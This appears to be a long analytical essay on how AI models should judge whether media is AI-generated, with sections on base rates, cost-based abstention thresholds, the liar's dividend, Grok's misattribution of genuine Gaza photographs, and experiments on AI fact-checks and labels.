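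Existing counts of AI-generated content don't give an assistant a base rate. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that about 12% of the images in election posts on X were AI-generated, but the rate depended on who was posting: 10% of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI-generated ones. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that confirmed or suspected AI content makes up about a quarter of Full Fact's checks, but that the share would have been only 8% had the study been run a year earlier. Fact-checkers also don't pick claims at random, so neither share can be applied to what an assistant is shown.

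News can change the mix of real and fake material within hours. Images of destruction spread quickly after protests in France on 17 October 2026. Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, describes a synthetic picture of a couple stripped to their underwear, which shocked many people. A big event brings a rush of both genuine footage and fakes, so an assistant can't be sure whether the share of fakes has gone up or down.

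Developers can't take the base rate from their test sets either. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake, and a model that called all 21 real images fake still scored 71% accuracy. The mix of real and fake examples in the training data also affects how often a detector makes this mistake. One of the speech detectors that Layton and colleagues tested called 54% of genuine recordings fake after training on a set that was 90% fake. When they added enough genuine speech to bring the fakes down to 25% of the set, it called only 0.09% of genuine recordings fake. Some of that improvement may be because the added speech and the test recordings came partly from the same collection.

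### When to give no verdict

An assistant can also abstain, and a simple comparison of costs shows when it should. Let p be the probability that an item is fake, a the cost of a miss, b the cost of a false alarm and d the cost of abstaining. A correct verdict costs nothing. The average cost of each answer is then:

- "fake": (1 − p) × b, because this answer is wrong only if the item is genuine
- "real": p × a, because this answer is wrong only if the item is fake
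- no verdict: d

Here, p is the probability that the item is fake, a is the harm from calling a fake item "real", b is the harm from calling a real item "fake", and d is the harm from abstaining. Saying "fake" does less expected harm than abstaining when (1 − p) × b is less than d, or p > 1 − d/b. Saying "real" does less expected harm than abstaining when p × a is less than d, or p < d/a. The assistant should abstain when p is between those two thresholds. The harms can be measured in any unit, because only their ratios matter.

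If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as none (a = b = 10 and d = 1), the assistant should say "fake" when p, the probability that the item is fake, is above 90%, say "real" when p is below 10%, and otherwise abstain.

With these penalties, B should give only some of its verdicts. If 5% of items are fake, an item B calls "real" has a 0.7% chance of being fake, so B can safely give that verdict. But its "fake" verdicts are only 75% likely to be right, so it should abstain instead of giving them. If half of items are fake, B should give its "fake" verdicts and withhold its "real" ones, because 12% of those would be wrong. B can safely give both only when the base rate is between about 13% and 46%. An assistant that doesn't know its base rate could work out p for the lowest and highest plausible rates, and give a verdict only if p meets the threshold at both.

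With a and b both at 10, a coin toss has an average penalty of 5, so an assistant should never abstain if d, the penalty for abstaining, is more than 5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the same limit, requiring the penalty for abstaining to be less than half the penalty for an error.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" an item instead of classifying it. The usual form of Chow's rule gives every error the same penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it for two classes, with c as the penalty for rejecting an item when the penalty for an error is 1. The system answers if the probability of one class is above 1 − c or below c, and rejects the item otherwise. It doesn't need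 the exact probability. If c is 0.2, for example, 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose someone uploads a photograph that appears to show soldiers killing prisoners. A false alarm could discredit real evidence of a war crime. A miss also does harm, because a fabricated atrocity can provoke revenge. But other people will probably examine such an important picture before a court or government acts on it. We might set b at 100, a at 20 and d at 1.

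Now suppose a user uploads a photo of an online partner they have never met, who is asking them for money. A miss could cost the user their savings, while a false alarm might lead to an awkward conversation. Here we might set a at 100, b at 5 and d at 1.

| Case | Miss (a) | False alarm (b) | Abstaining (d) | Say "fake" if p is above | Say "real" if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
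| War-crime photo | 20 | 100 | 1 | 99% | 5% |
| Suspected romance scam | 100 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 1% |

The same evidence can therefore justify different answers in different cases. If half the items are fake, a "fake" verdict from A is 81% likely to be right, which is enough for the suspected scam but not for the other two cases. A "fake" verdict from B is 98% likely to be right, which is also enough when both mistakes are equally harmful, but not for the war-crime photo.

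Another reason an assistant should be reluctant to say "real" in the scam case is that scammers often use stolen photographs of real people. Even if the assistant could be certain that a camera took the picture, the person in it might not be the one sending the messages.

The scam case also shows a problem with the rule. If the user is about to send money and won't stop unless warned, abstaining does more harm. Raising d to 3 lowers the threshold for "fake" to 40%, so the assistant would call a photo fake even when it was probably genuine. That might protect the user's savings, but it would misstate the evidence. The assistant could instead say that it can't tell whether the photo is genuine and advise the user not to send money. The rule picks the least harmful of only three answers, so it can miss better ones like this.

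### Can the assistant trust its own probability?

Chow's rule works only if p is accurate. Hendrickx and colleagues say it isn't appropriate when a model's confidence scores are estimates, as an assistant's always are. They describe an alternative that sets the thresholds from the model's hit and false-alarm rates at different cut-offs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also found that errors in the probabilities stop Chow's rule from giving the best trade-off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

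A well-calibrated confidence score, like B's in the portrait test, depends on the mix of real and fake items in that test. Suppose B gives a picture a 90% chance of being fake, or odds of 9 to 1, and this is correct when half the pictures are fake. If only 5% of the pictures people submit are fake, the odds should be 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. For the chance to be 90% with that mix, B's original score would have to be 99.4%.

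Developers' instructions can hide an assumption about how common fakes are. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) asks a model for the probability that an image is AI-generated, tells it not to assume any particular share of fakes, and reserves 50 for truly ambiguous images. But if an image gives no evidence either way, the probability that it is fake is the base rate, so a model that answers 50 is in effect assuming that half the images are fake.

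Error rates measured on clean files will probably also understate how often an assistant misjudges screenshots and reposts. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the images that the detectors misjudged were more compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something new. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain, ambiguous evidence and an item unlike anything in the training data. The cost rule handles only the first. If a new generator leaves none of the flaws a model has learned to detect, the model may estimate a 2% chance that the picture is fake and call it real. A developer would need a separate check for unfamiliar material, or at least frequent tests on new generators.

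### Who decides what a mistake costs?

Someone has to choose a, b and d, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that people using such systems usually don't know how much harm each kind of error does. *WildFakeToolBench* tells its model that both mistakes are equally damaging. That is reasonable for comparing detectors but would be a poor choice for the war-crime photo or the scam.

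Even within one organisation, people can disagree about which errors are worse. Layton and colleagues describe a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, about four of them deepfakes. One detector catches all four but wrongly flags 1,182 genuine calls, while a simpler one catches only two but wrongly flags 38. A manager worried about fraud might prefer the first, but the employee who has to check every flagged call has good reason to prefer the second.

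The company that makes an assistant decides how to weigh wrong answers against abstentions, but it bears few of the consequences. It may lose users if its assistant often abstains while a rival's gives confident answers, but it loses much less if the assistant wrongly calls a stranger's photograph fake. Companies left to themselves will therefore probably treat abstention as worse than it is for everyone else. Grok's 2.1% abstention rate in early 2026 is at least consistent with that.

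The harm a wrong answer does also depends on how people use it. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, argue that a detector's score may be good enough to decide which items to review first but far too weak to support a public accusation. When Grok calls a picture fake in a reply on X, everyone reading the thread can see it, and the person who posted the picture may have to defend it. A false alarm should be treated as a more serious error there than in a private chat.

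### One wrong answer, many users

B's false-alarm rate would produce 15,000 wrong answers for every million genuine pictures, but that total alone isn't a reason to make the thresholds stricter. If a thousand people ask about the same video, a wrong verdict may do a thousand times as much harm, but abstaining also leaves a thousand people without an answer. If a, b and d are all multiplied by the same number, neither threshold changes.

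The harm from errors may well grow faster than the number of users, and if it does, the thresholds should change. If a thousand people judged a genuine video for themselves, some would get it right and could correct the others. If they all asked one assistant, they might all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. For widely shared items, a and b should therefore be larger relative to d than they are for a private holiday photo.

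The company can also justify more work on an item that many people ask about. A human check takes about as much work for ten people as for a million, so it soon becomes worthwhile for a viral video, and the company can then give everyone the result.

### Evidence from outside the picture

An assistant that would otherwise abstain can look for more evidence. Suppose 5% of items are fake and B calls a picture fake, so the odds that it is fake are 3 to 1. A search then finds the same picture in a news agency's archive, with a date and a photographer's name. If a genuine photograph is 500 times as likely as a fake to have such a record, the odds fall to 3 to 500, and p drops from 75% to 0.6%. Examining the pixels again would rarely change p that much. If the two possible errors are equally bad, the assistant can now say "real".

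Search can also expose a fake. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that two online detectors put the chance of AI-generated content at 99% or more. It also identifies the original photo, published in June 2025, which shows only Trump. The original is better evidence than the scores because readers can compare the two pictures themselves.

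A second detector adds less information if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as the models in the legal-evidence test often did. If two detectors as good as B made independent mistakes, two "fake" verdicts would raise the probability of a fake from 5% to 99.4%. If the second detector always repeated the first one's answer, the probability would stay at 75%, the same as after one verdict.

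Some items will remain uncertain after a search. According to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, fact-checkers can often find the authentic video used to make a deepfake, but audio-only recordings are much harder to check. Experts' tools may be inconclusive, and a skilled impersonator could have produced the voice without AI. An assistant should therefore expect to abstain more often on audio. Even Full Fact's published articles unequivocally reported AI involvement in only 33 of the study's 112 cases, and said AI was "almost certainly" involved in another 13.

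An assistant also needs a separate probability for each question a user might be asking, such as whether an image is authentic and whether the event it shows happened. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) found that the picture from the October protests was AI-generated, but described the robbery it depicted as unconfirmed.

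## Who gains when real footage is called fake?

When an assistant wrongly calls a real war-crime photograph fake, the harm is so great partly because people who want the evidence doubted can quote the assistant. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called the advantage such people have the liar's dividend. Once people know that realistic forgeries exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more easily escape blame just by calling it fake.

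Such a denial can spread doubt by suggesting that nobody can tell what is real any more. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. It can also rally supporters by blaming the recording on enemies. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that his opponents were releasing "phony" tapes of him to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes were real.

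Doubt is the easier route to put into numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a problem of inference, in which a denial is as credible as listeners think fakes are common. Suppose a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a reasonable listener should assign to a recording being fake:

| Before any check | After the detector passes it | After the detector calls it fake |
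|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 61% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |

If the recording is genuine, these figures measure how easily a liar can dismiss it as fake. A correct verdict makes that harder, while a false alarm makes it far easier, even if the listener had little suspicion to begin with.

Content Credentials would help people whose recordings carry them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that recordings without them would become easier to deny. If 90% of genuine recordings had a credential and fakes never did, the 3% chance of a fake in the table would rise to 26% for a recording without one. This would harm witnesses who leave out identifying data for their own safety.

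### What the experiments found

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, and registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, although they later changed parts of the plan. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, said something offensive. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented statement that dismissed the story as fake, either by spreading doubt or by rallying supporters. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

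Among people who had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 standard deviations for spreading doubt and 0.21 for rallying supporters. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Rallying worked best on members of the politician's own party but also won over some people from the other party.

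Video was much harder to deny than text. Two of the experiments used video, which gave four comparisons between a denial and silence. Only one showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians used the denial to rally supporters in November 2022. The same denial had failed against video in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, which may have made the claim more believable. But the later experiment also came just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger. The wording may also have made video harder to deny, because politicians had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, while in the text versions they only had to say that the story was false.

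The evidence is less clear on whether the denials changed what people believed. In the fifth experiment, which asked most directly whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments mostly found no change in belief, even when support for the politician rose. Some people may have liked a politician who fought back, whether or not they accepted the excuse.

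In the third experiment, calling the story fake won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily have been chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that mentioning fakes makes a denial work better. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, so it is unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from fakes.

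The second experiment also showed some people a fact check that rejected the politician's claim. Spreading doubt raised support by 0.08 standard deviations among people who didn't see the fact check, but the gain disappeared among those who did. This is encouraging, though the gain without a fact check was so small and uncertain that there was little to reverse.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger effect with video. In early 2024 they showed each of 182 people in Germany one of two genuine clips of American politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

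| | Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (video) | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,467 American adults | 182 people in Germany, mostly students |
| Scandal | Offensive remarks | Apparent drunkenness at work |
| Denial compared with | Silence | An apology |
| What they rated | Support for the politician | Leadership ability |
| Result | One gain in four comparisons | Higher ratings for both politicians |

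On a seven-point scale, the deepfake claim raised one politician's leadership rating from 2.97 to 4.39 and the other's from 3.01 to 4.07. The average gain was roughly one standard deviation, several times larger than any effect Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found.

Much of that difference may come from the comparison with an apology, which confirms the offence. The gap between the two groups therefore combines any benefit of lying with the damage from confessing. The study had no group that saw the politician stay silent, so it can't separate the two effects. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that only about a sixth of the gain came from people thinking the video was manipulated. The participants had no party loyalties at stake and hardly any prior knowledge of the politicians, which could have made them easier to sway.

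People did rate both clips as more likely to be manipulated after a deepfake claim than after an apology, though. Viewers were unsure about one genuine clip even after reading an apology in which its subject accepted that it was real. They rated it 4.09 on average, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant manipulated.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A politician caught on video may gain little by calling the footage a deepfake instead of saying nothing, and still do far better than one who admits everything. Both studies predate most of the AI video that people now see, so repeating the American experiments today could well show a larger benefit from calling real video fake.

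### Denials from every side

In an interview on 14 July 2026, a Fox News reporter asked President Donald Trump whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where images showed what appeared to be fragments of American Tomahawk missiles. Trump said that it was possible, but that it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* (Novak, 2026) found no evidence that they were, and independent researchers had concluded that a Tomahawk hit the school. Trump's remark shows how someone can cast doubt on images without having to claim that they are fake.

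Trump was more definite in March 2026, when he said that footage of a huge rally for Iran's assassinated Supreme Leader was "totally AI-generated" and that the rally never happened. Two days later he accused the BBC of using AI to put words in his mouth. The BBC had not used AI, but it had misleadingly joined two parts of his speech of 6 January 2021. If asked only whether that clip was AI-generated, an assistant could correctly say no and leave the user thinking that Trump had no grounds for complaint. Novak also quotes Trump as advising, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI".

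Trump's critics in Iran's government have faced the same tactic from others. After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated, and that later checks confirmed it was genuine. Bereaved families had to prove that their children were dead. The Iranian state had itself spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

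Sometimes the audience, rather than anyone in power, rejects real material as fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, calls such material a "perceived AI deepfake". In Gaza, a displaced young man named Saeed Ismail was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to the garbled English on his blanket, but such text is common on cheap mass-produced textiles. Odd lettering caused the same false alarm with genuine receipts in the legal-evidence test.

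People can also alter a real image to make it look fake. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a genuine photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. Others then shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. A detector that flagged the altered picture would have been correct, but it would also have helped discredit a real injury. An investigator, Tal Hagin, found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

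### The photographs of hungry children in Gaza

In July and August 2025, Grok wrongly described genuine photographs of at least three hungry children in Gaza as old pictures from other wars. To someone who wants to deny the hunger, this is just as useful as calling the photographs AI-generated would have been.

The first picture showed a girl in a crowd, pleading for food. Abdel Kareem Hana took it in Gaza City on 26 July for the Associated Press (AP). The next day an account on X posted it with the correct location, and the post drew more than five million views. When users asked Grok about the picture, it identified her as a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014.

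*Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) collected several versions of Grok's answer about the photo. One credited Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer, and another cited "multiple fact-checks". Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl with similar features, but none of those pictures matched the photo. The account that posted the photo had captioned it correctly, but when a user asked whether the account was propagandist, Grok said that its post spread misinformation, "aligning with propaganda tactics".

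After other users objected and added notes, Grok identified the photo as Hana's on 28 July. About 30 hours later it again identified the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq. By then people were sharing its answers on X and Facebook, and DW found that many used them to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reports that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE also had to debunk a claim that the picture was AI-generated. This claim contradicted the Yazidi story, but it also gave people a reason to ignore the girl.

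Grok also wrongly said that a photograph of a starving Gazan child, taken in July by Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP, was from Yemen in 2016. The French newspaper Libération had published the picture, and Grok's error led internet users to accuse the paper of manipulation, according to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025).

Grok gave the same place and year for pictures of Yazan, a two-year-old boy. US Senator Bernie Sanders had posted them to rebut the Israeli prime minister's claim that there was no starvation in Gaza. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced social media users' false claim about the pictures to Grok's replies under Sanders's post. In Portugal, the news agency Lusa (2025) found a commentator repeating the false claim, apparently relying on Grok.

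The evidence against Grok's answer was unusually good, because photographers from AP, AFP and the Turkish agency Anadolu had each taken pictures of Yazan in the same refugee camp. DW notes that Yazan reportedly had a genetic disease as well as malnutrition, so it was fair to ask how much his condition alone showed about the famine. Grok's false answer shifted the argument to whether he was in Gaza at all.

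On 3 August the French member of parliament Aymeric Caron posted al-Qattaa's photograph of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, taken in Gaza City the day before. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni girl photographed in 2018, and people accused Caron of spreading disinformation. Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk’s AI Grok for ‘spreading fake news’* (2025) reports that Caron called Grok a "dangerous tool for misinformation". Grok replied that it had been wrong, but repeated the error the next day. A user who checked its answer with another assistant could also have been misled. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, placed Mariam in Yemen too, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

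Many people who repeated these answers probably believed them. The denial still benefits anyone who wants the hunger ignored, and that person may not have had to lie.

### What an assistant adds to a denial

A politician who calls a recording fake has an obvious motive. An assistant seems to have none, so a wrong verdict gives the politician an apparently neutral witness. Only some of the steps in that argument have direct evidence behind them:

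| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A false denial wins support | Experiments found this for written reports, with mixed results for video |
| Assistants reject genuine evidence | Tests and real cases both show it |
| People quote the verdict to dismiss the evidence | Journalists documented it with the Gaza photographs |
| The verdict makes a denial more convincing | Inference: neither set of experiments included an assistant |
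| Vague doubt from an assistant also helps the denier | Inference |

The American experiments make the fourth step plausible. A fact check weakened a politician's lie, so support from a third party might strengthen one. A verdict with a photographer's name and a date also looks more like evidence than a politician's complaint does. But many of the people who shared Grok's answers may already have thought that the Gaza pictures were propaganda, so Grok may have given them an argument without changing what they believed. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by showing people the same denial with and without a screenshot of an assistant's verdict.

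Even if an assistant is usually right, someone who wants to deny real footage can also ask it repeatedly and quote only the answer that suits them. Suppose an assistant has a 5% chance of calling a genuine video fake each time it is asked. If the answers are independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one "fake". Real answers are probably less independent than that, but Grok's replies about the girl in Gaza changed from one day to the next, so both sides could find one to quote.

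Deniers can also benefit when a fake is mistaken for real footage. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator, Eyal Yakoby, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the massacre of protesters that January. The killings were real, but fact-checkers soon exposed the image as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this strengthened the Iranian government's case that all evidence of the killings was suspect. They don't measure how many people were persuaded, but an assistant that had vouched for the image would have spread it further and made its exposure more damaging.

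### The cost of doubting everything

An assistant could avoid most false verdicts by answering every question with "this could be AI-generated". That is true of almost any picture, so it doesn't help the user judge a particular one. A perfectly logical listener would ignore the warning, but someone who hears it about every picture might conclude that fakes are very common, and move from the first row of the earlier table to the second. The liar's room would then grow from 10% to 50%, even though nobody had examined the evidence. The reply also repeats the argument of a politician who is spreading doubt and only needs people to accept that the recording might be fake.

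Events in Iran show how general doubt can harm people. Alimardani and Rigot report that during the attacks of June 2025, after decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths, until they saw the damage for themselves. Others couldn't tell whether evacuation messages were real, because fake alerts were circulating alongside official ones. AI was only one cause of this confusion, and nothing suggests that assistants created it. Still, being told that any message might be fake doesn't help a person decide whether to leave home. By the fifth day of the 2026 war, people were already flagging real images as false, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*.

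People can also doubt the wrong thing about a video. In May 2025, a video showed Palestinians waiting and cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by the United States and Israel. Many people called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics, found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that viewers had good reason to distrust the group and the impression that Palestinians welcomed it, but that the footage was real. An assistant that said "It could be AI" would have encouraged viewers to keep arguing about whether the video was generated instead of what it left out.

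With some genuine evidence, an honest assistant has little choice but to abstain. During the crackdown of January 2026, people in the Iranian city of Shiraz photographed blood on a pavement. Guards at checkpoints were searching phones for protest footage, and raising a phone any higher might have attracted attention, so each picture showed only the ground, with no signs or buildings to check. A government that makes filming dangerous also makes the surviving pictures harder to verify, and it benefits when an assistant can't confirm them. Guessing "real" wouldn't solve this, because a picture of a stained pavement is easy to fake.

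Abstaining therefore probably does more harm when the evidence is genuine. The earlier war-crime example set that harm at 1 whether the photo was genuine or fake. Suppose it is 5 for a genuine photo and still 1 for a fake one, and the harm from wrong verdicts is unchanged. The assistant should then say "real" whenever the chance of a fake is below about 21%, instead of 5%, while the threshold for saying "fake" stays at about 99%. Few users would want an assistant to say simply "real" when it put the chance of a fake at one in five. But the greater harm does justify more effort before abstaining. A reverse image search traced the photo of the girl in Gaza to AP, which had published it in a set of 11 pictures from the same community kitchen. An assistant that said "I can't tell" without running that search would have avoided Grok's mistake, but it would have left the false story about Iraq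 unanswered.

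## Does asking an assistant help people judge?

An assistant's verdict matters only if it changes what the person who asked believes, and people may disregard the verdict whether it is right or wrong. To find out whether assistants help, researchers have to measure how often people judge correctly after asking, and how often they do so later without the assistant.

### Help that ends with the conversation

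In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed news pictures and headlines with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some stories were true but sounded unlikely, such as one about Donald Trump at a McDonald's, and others were believable fabrications. Each person judged four stories, discussed each with the AI for three rounds, and judged it again. They then judged four new stories alone.

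People judged correctly about 60% of the time before the conversations and about 90% afterwards, but fell back to 60% on the new stories. The 1,310 exchanges changed their minds about particular stories without making them better at judging new ones.

The experiment can't show what happens when the AI is wrong, because the researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer. They had also chosen the best of several set-ups. In a small trial, the AI was always right when it could see the picture and search for the headline, but only 43% of the time when it could see the picture but not search. The jump to 90% therefore reflects the benefit of talking to an unusually well-informed assistant.

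*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, month-long study by the same team. In each of three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, the 67 participants judged stories alone, discussed them with the AI, and then judged new ones alone. The researchers removed six of the original 55 stories because the AI had misjudged them, so this study didn't test a mistaken assistant either.

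| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with just before | +21 points on average |
| Alone before the AI session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points, which could be chance |
| Alone straight after the AI session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |

The last drop came almost entirely from fabricated stories, which people increasingly accepted as real. They may have stopped looking hard because they were used to the AI doing it, or they may have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session. No group did the same task for a month without an AI, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Scores at the start of each session, when people were fresh, are a better measure of lasting skill, and they show no clear change.

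Some participants thought they had learned more than the scores suggest. Eighteen of the 67 started out sceptical of the AI and came to trust it, and one of them reported learning from it to compare sources. Participants tended to judge better on their own after conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions, but this was one of many correlations the researchers examined and may not replicate.

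People can learn to spot fakes with training. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) taught people to look for particular flaws in AI-generated faces, such as hair that merges with skin. In an experiment with 524 people, training improved accuracy in most conditions, and accuracy had not significantly declined among the 342 who returned five months later. Training on one generator's flaws usually helped more than general training, so the training will probably need updating as generators change.

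### When the assistant is wrong

The closest test of wrong answers used news headlines with pictures. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political stories, half of them false. Some people also saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, and others saw one written by people. ChatGPT gave these verdicts:

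| Headlines | "True" | "False" | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not help people separate true headlines from false ones, although it correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed that headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. Human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly because more people believed the true ones. ChatGPT could do little to raise belief in true headlines because it confirmed only three of them.

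ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and today's assistants would confirm many more of those headlines. But newer models won't necessarily make people better at noticing an error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless participants learned the correct answers. True claims had an advantage only in conversation, and only when the person was already confident of the truth. Someone asking about an unfamiliar video usually isn't confident of the truth and hasn't learned whether the assistant's earlier answers were correct.

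*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes a study that comes closer to testing authenticity verdicts. Participants judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance attributed to an AI or to people, and half of the guidance was wrong. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, AI tools may be more likely to mislead people who view AI favourably. These people are presumably also among the most likely to ask an assistant.

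An assistant that gives wrong answers can also make people less likely to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76, but they got fewer answers right. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

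The result comes from film trivia, not news footage, but it suggests a harm that accuracy scores don't measure. A person who would have ignored a dubious clip might ask an assistant about it, get a wrong answer, and share the clip with confidence.

But people don't always follow an AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people tended to resist an AI's confident predictions that someone was lying. The 373 participants read short accounts of personal experiences alongside the AI's predictions, according to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*. Calling a stranger's photograph fake can also sound like an accusation, so some users may resist that judgment even when it is correct. Nobody knows how far this reluctance carries over to pictures, since the user may not know who made them.

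### What labels do to belief

An assistant that says "this is AI-generated" does much the same job as a label on a post. It describes how the picture was made, but the user may take it as a judgment on whether the caption is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025 (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026).

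Everyone saw the same 24 mock social media posts and said whether they believed each claim. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI image or a real photograph, with six posts for each combination. For example, one post used an AI image with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*, and another used a real photograph with the false claim that a previously unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl.

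A control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images. For a third group, the researchers left the label off four of the AI images and put it on four real photographs.

| Post | Both labelled groups, compared with no labels | Some wrong labels, compared with all correct |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it | More people believed it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it | More people believed it |
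| False claim, real photograph | More people believed it | No clear difference |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People mostly seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. This helped them judge false claims with AI images, but it made them worse at judging true claims with AI images and false claims with real photographs.

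These effects were small. People correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But labels also reduced belief in true claims with AI images by roughly five percentage points, and made people roughly three points worse at rejecting false claims with real photographs (both figures are calculated from the study's statistical model). Overall, labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity, measured as d′, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them.

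That overall result depends on the mix of posts. Few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so labels would do less harm to true stories than the experiment suggests. But miscaptioned photographs are common. If people take a missing label to mean that a claim is true, they become easier to fool with old-fashioned misinformation such as the Glasgow fire video.

Labelling errors misled people mainly when an AI image was missing its label, which made a false claim shown with the image easier to believe. People are also most likely to meet this kind of error. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI signals, and only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of posts on high-risk topics.

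The experiment is less informative about false alarms. People believed photographs less when they were wrongly labelled, but each person saw only four of these and the change could have been chance. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which false labels made an authentic political speech less credible. That research and the drop in belief that DeVerna and colleagues measured are fair evidence that a false alarm can discredit something true.

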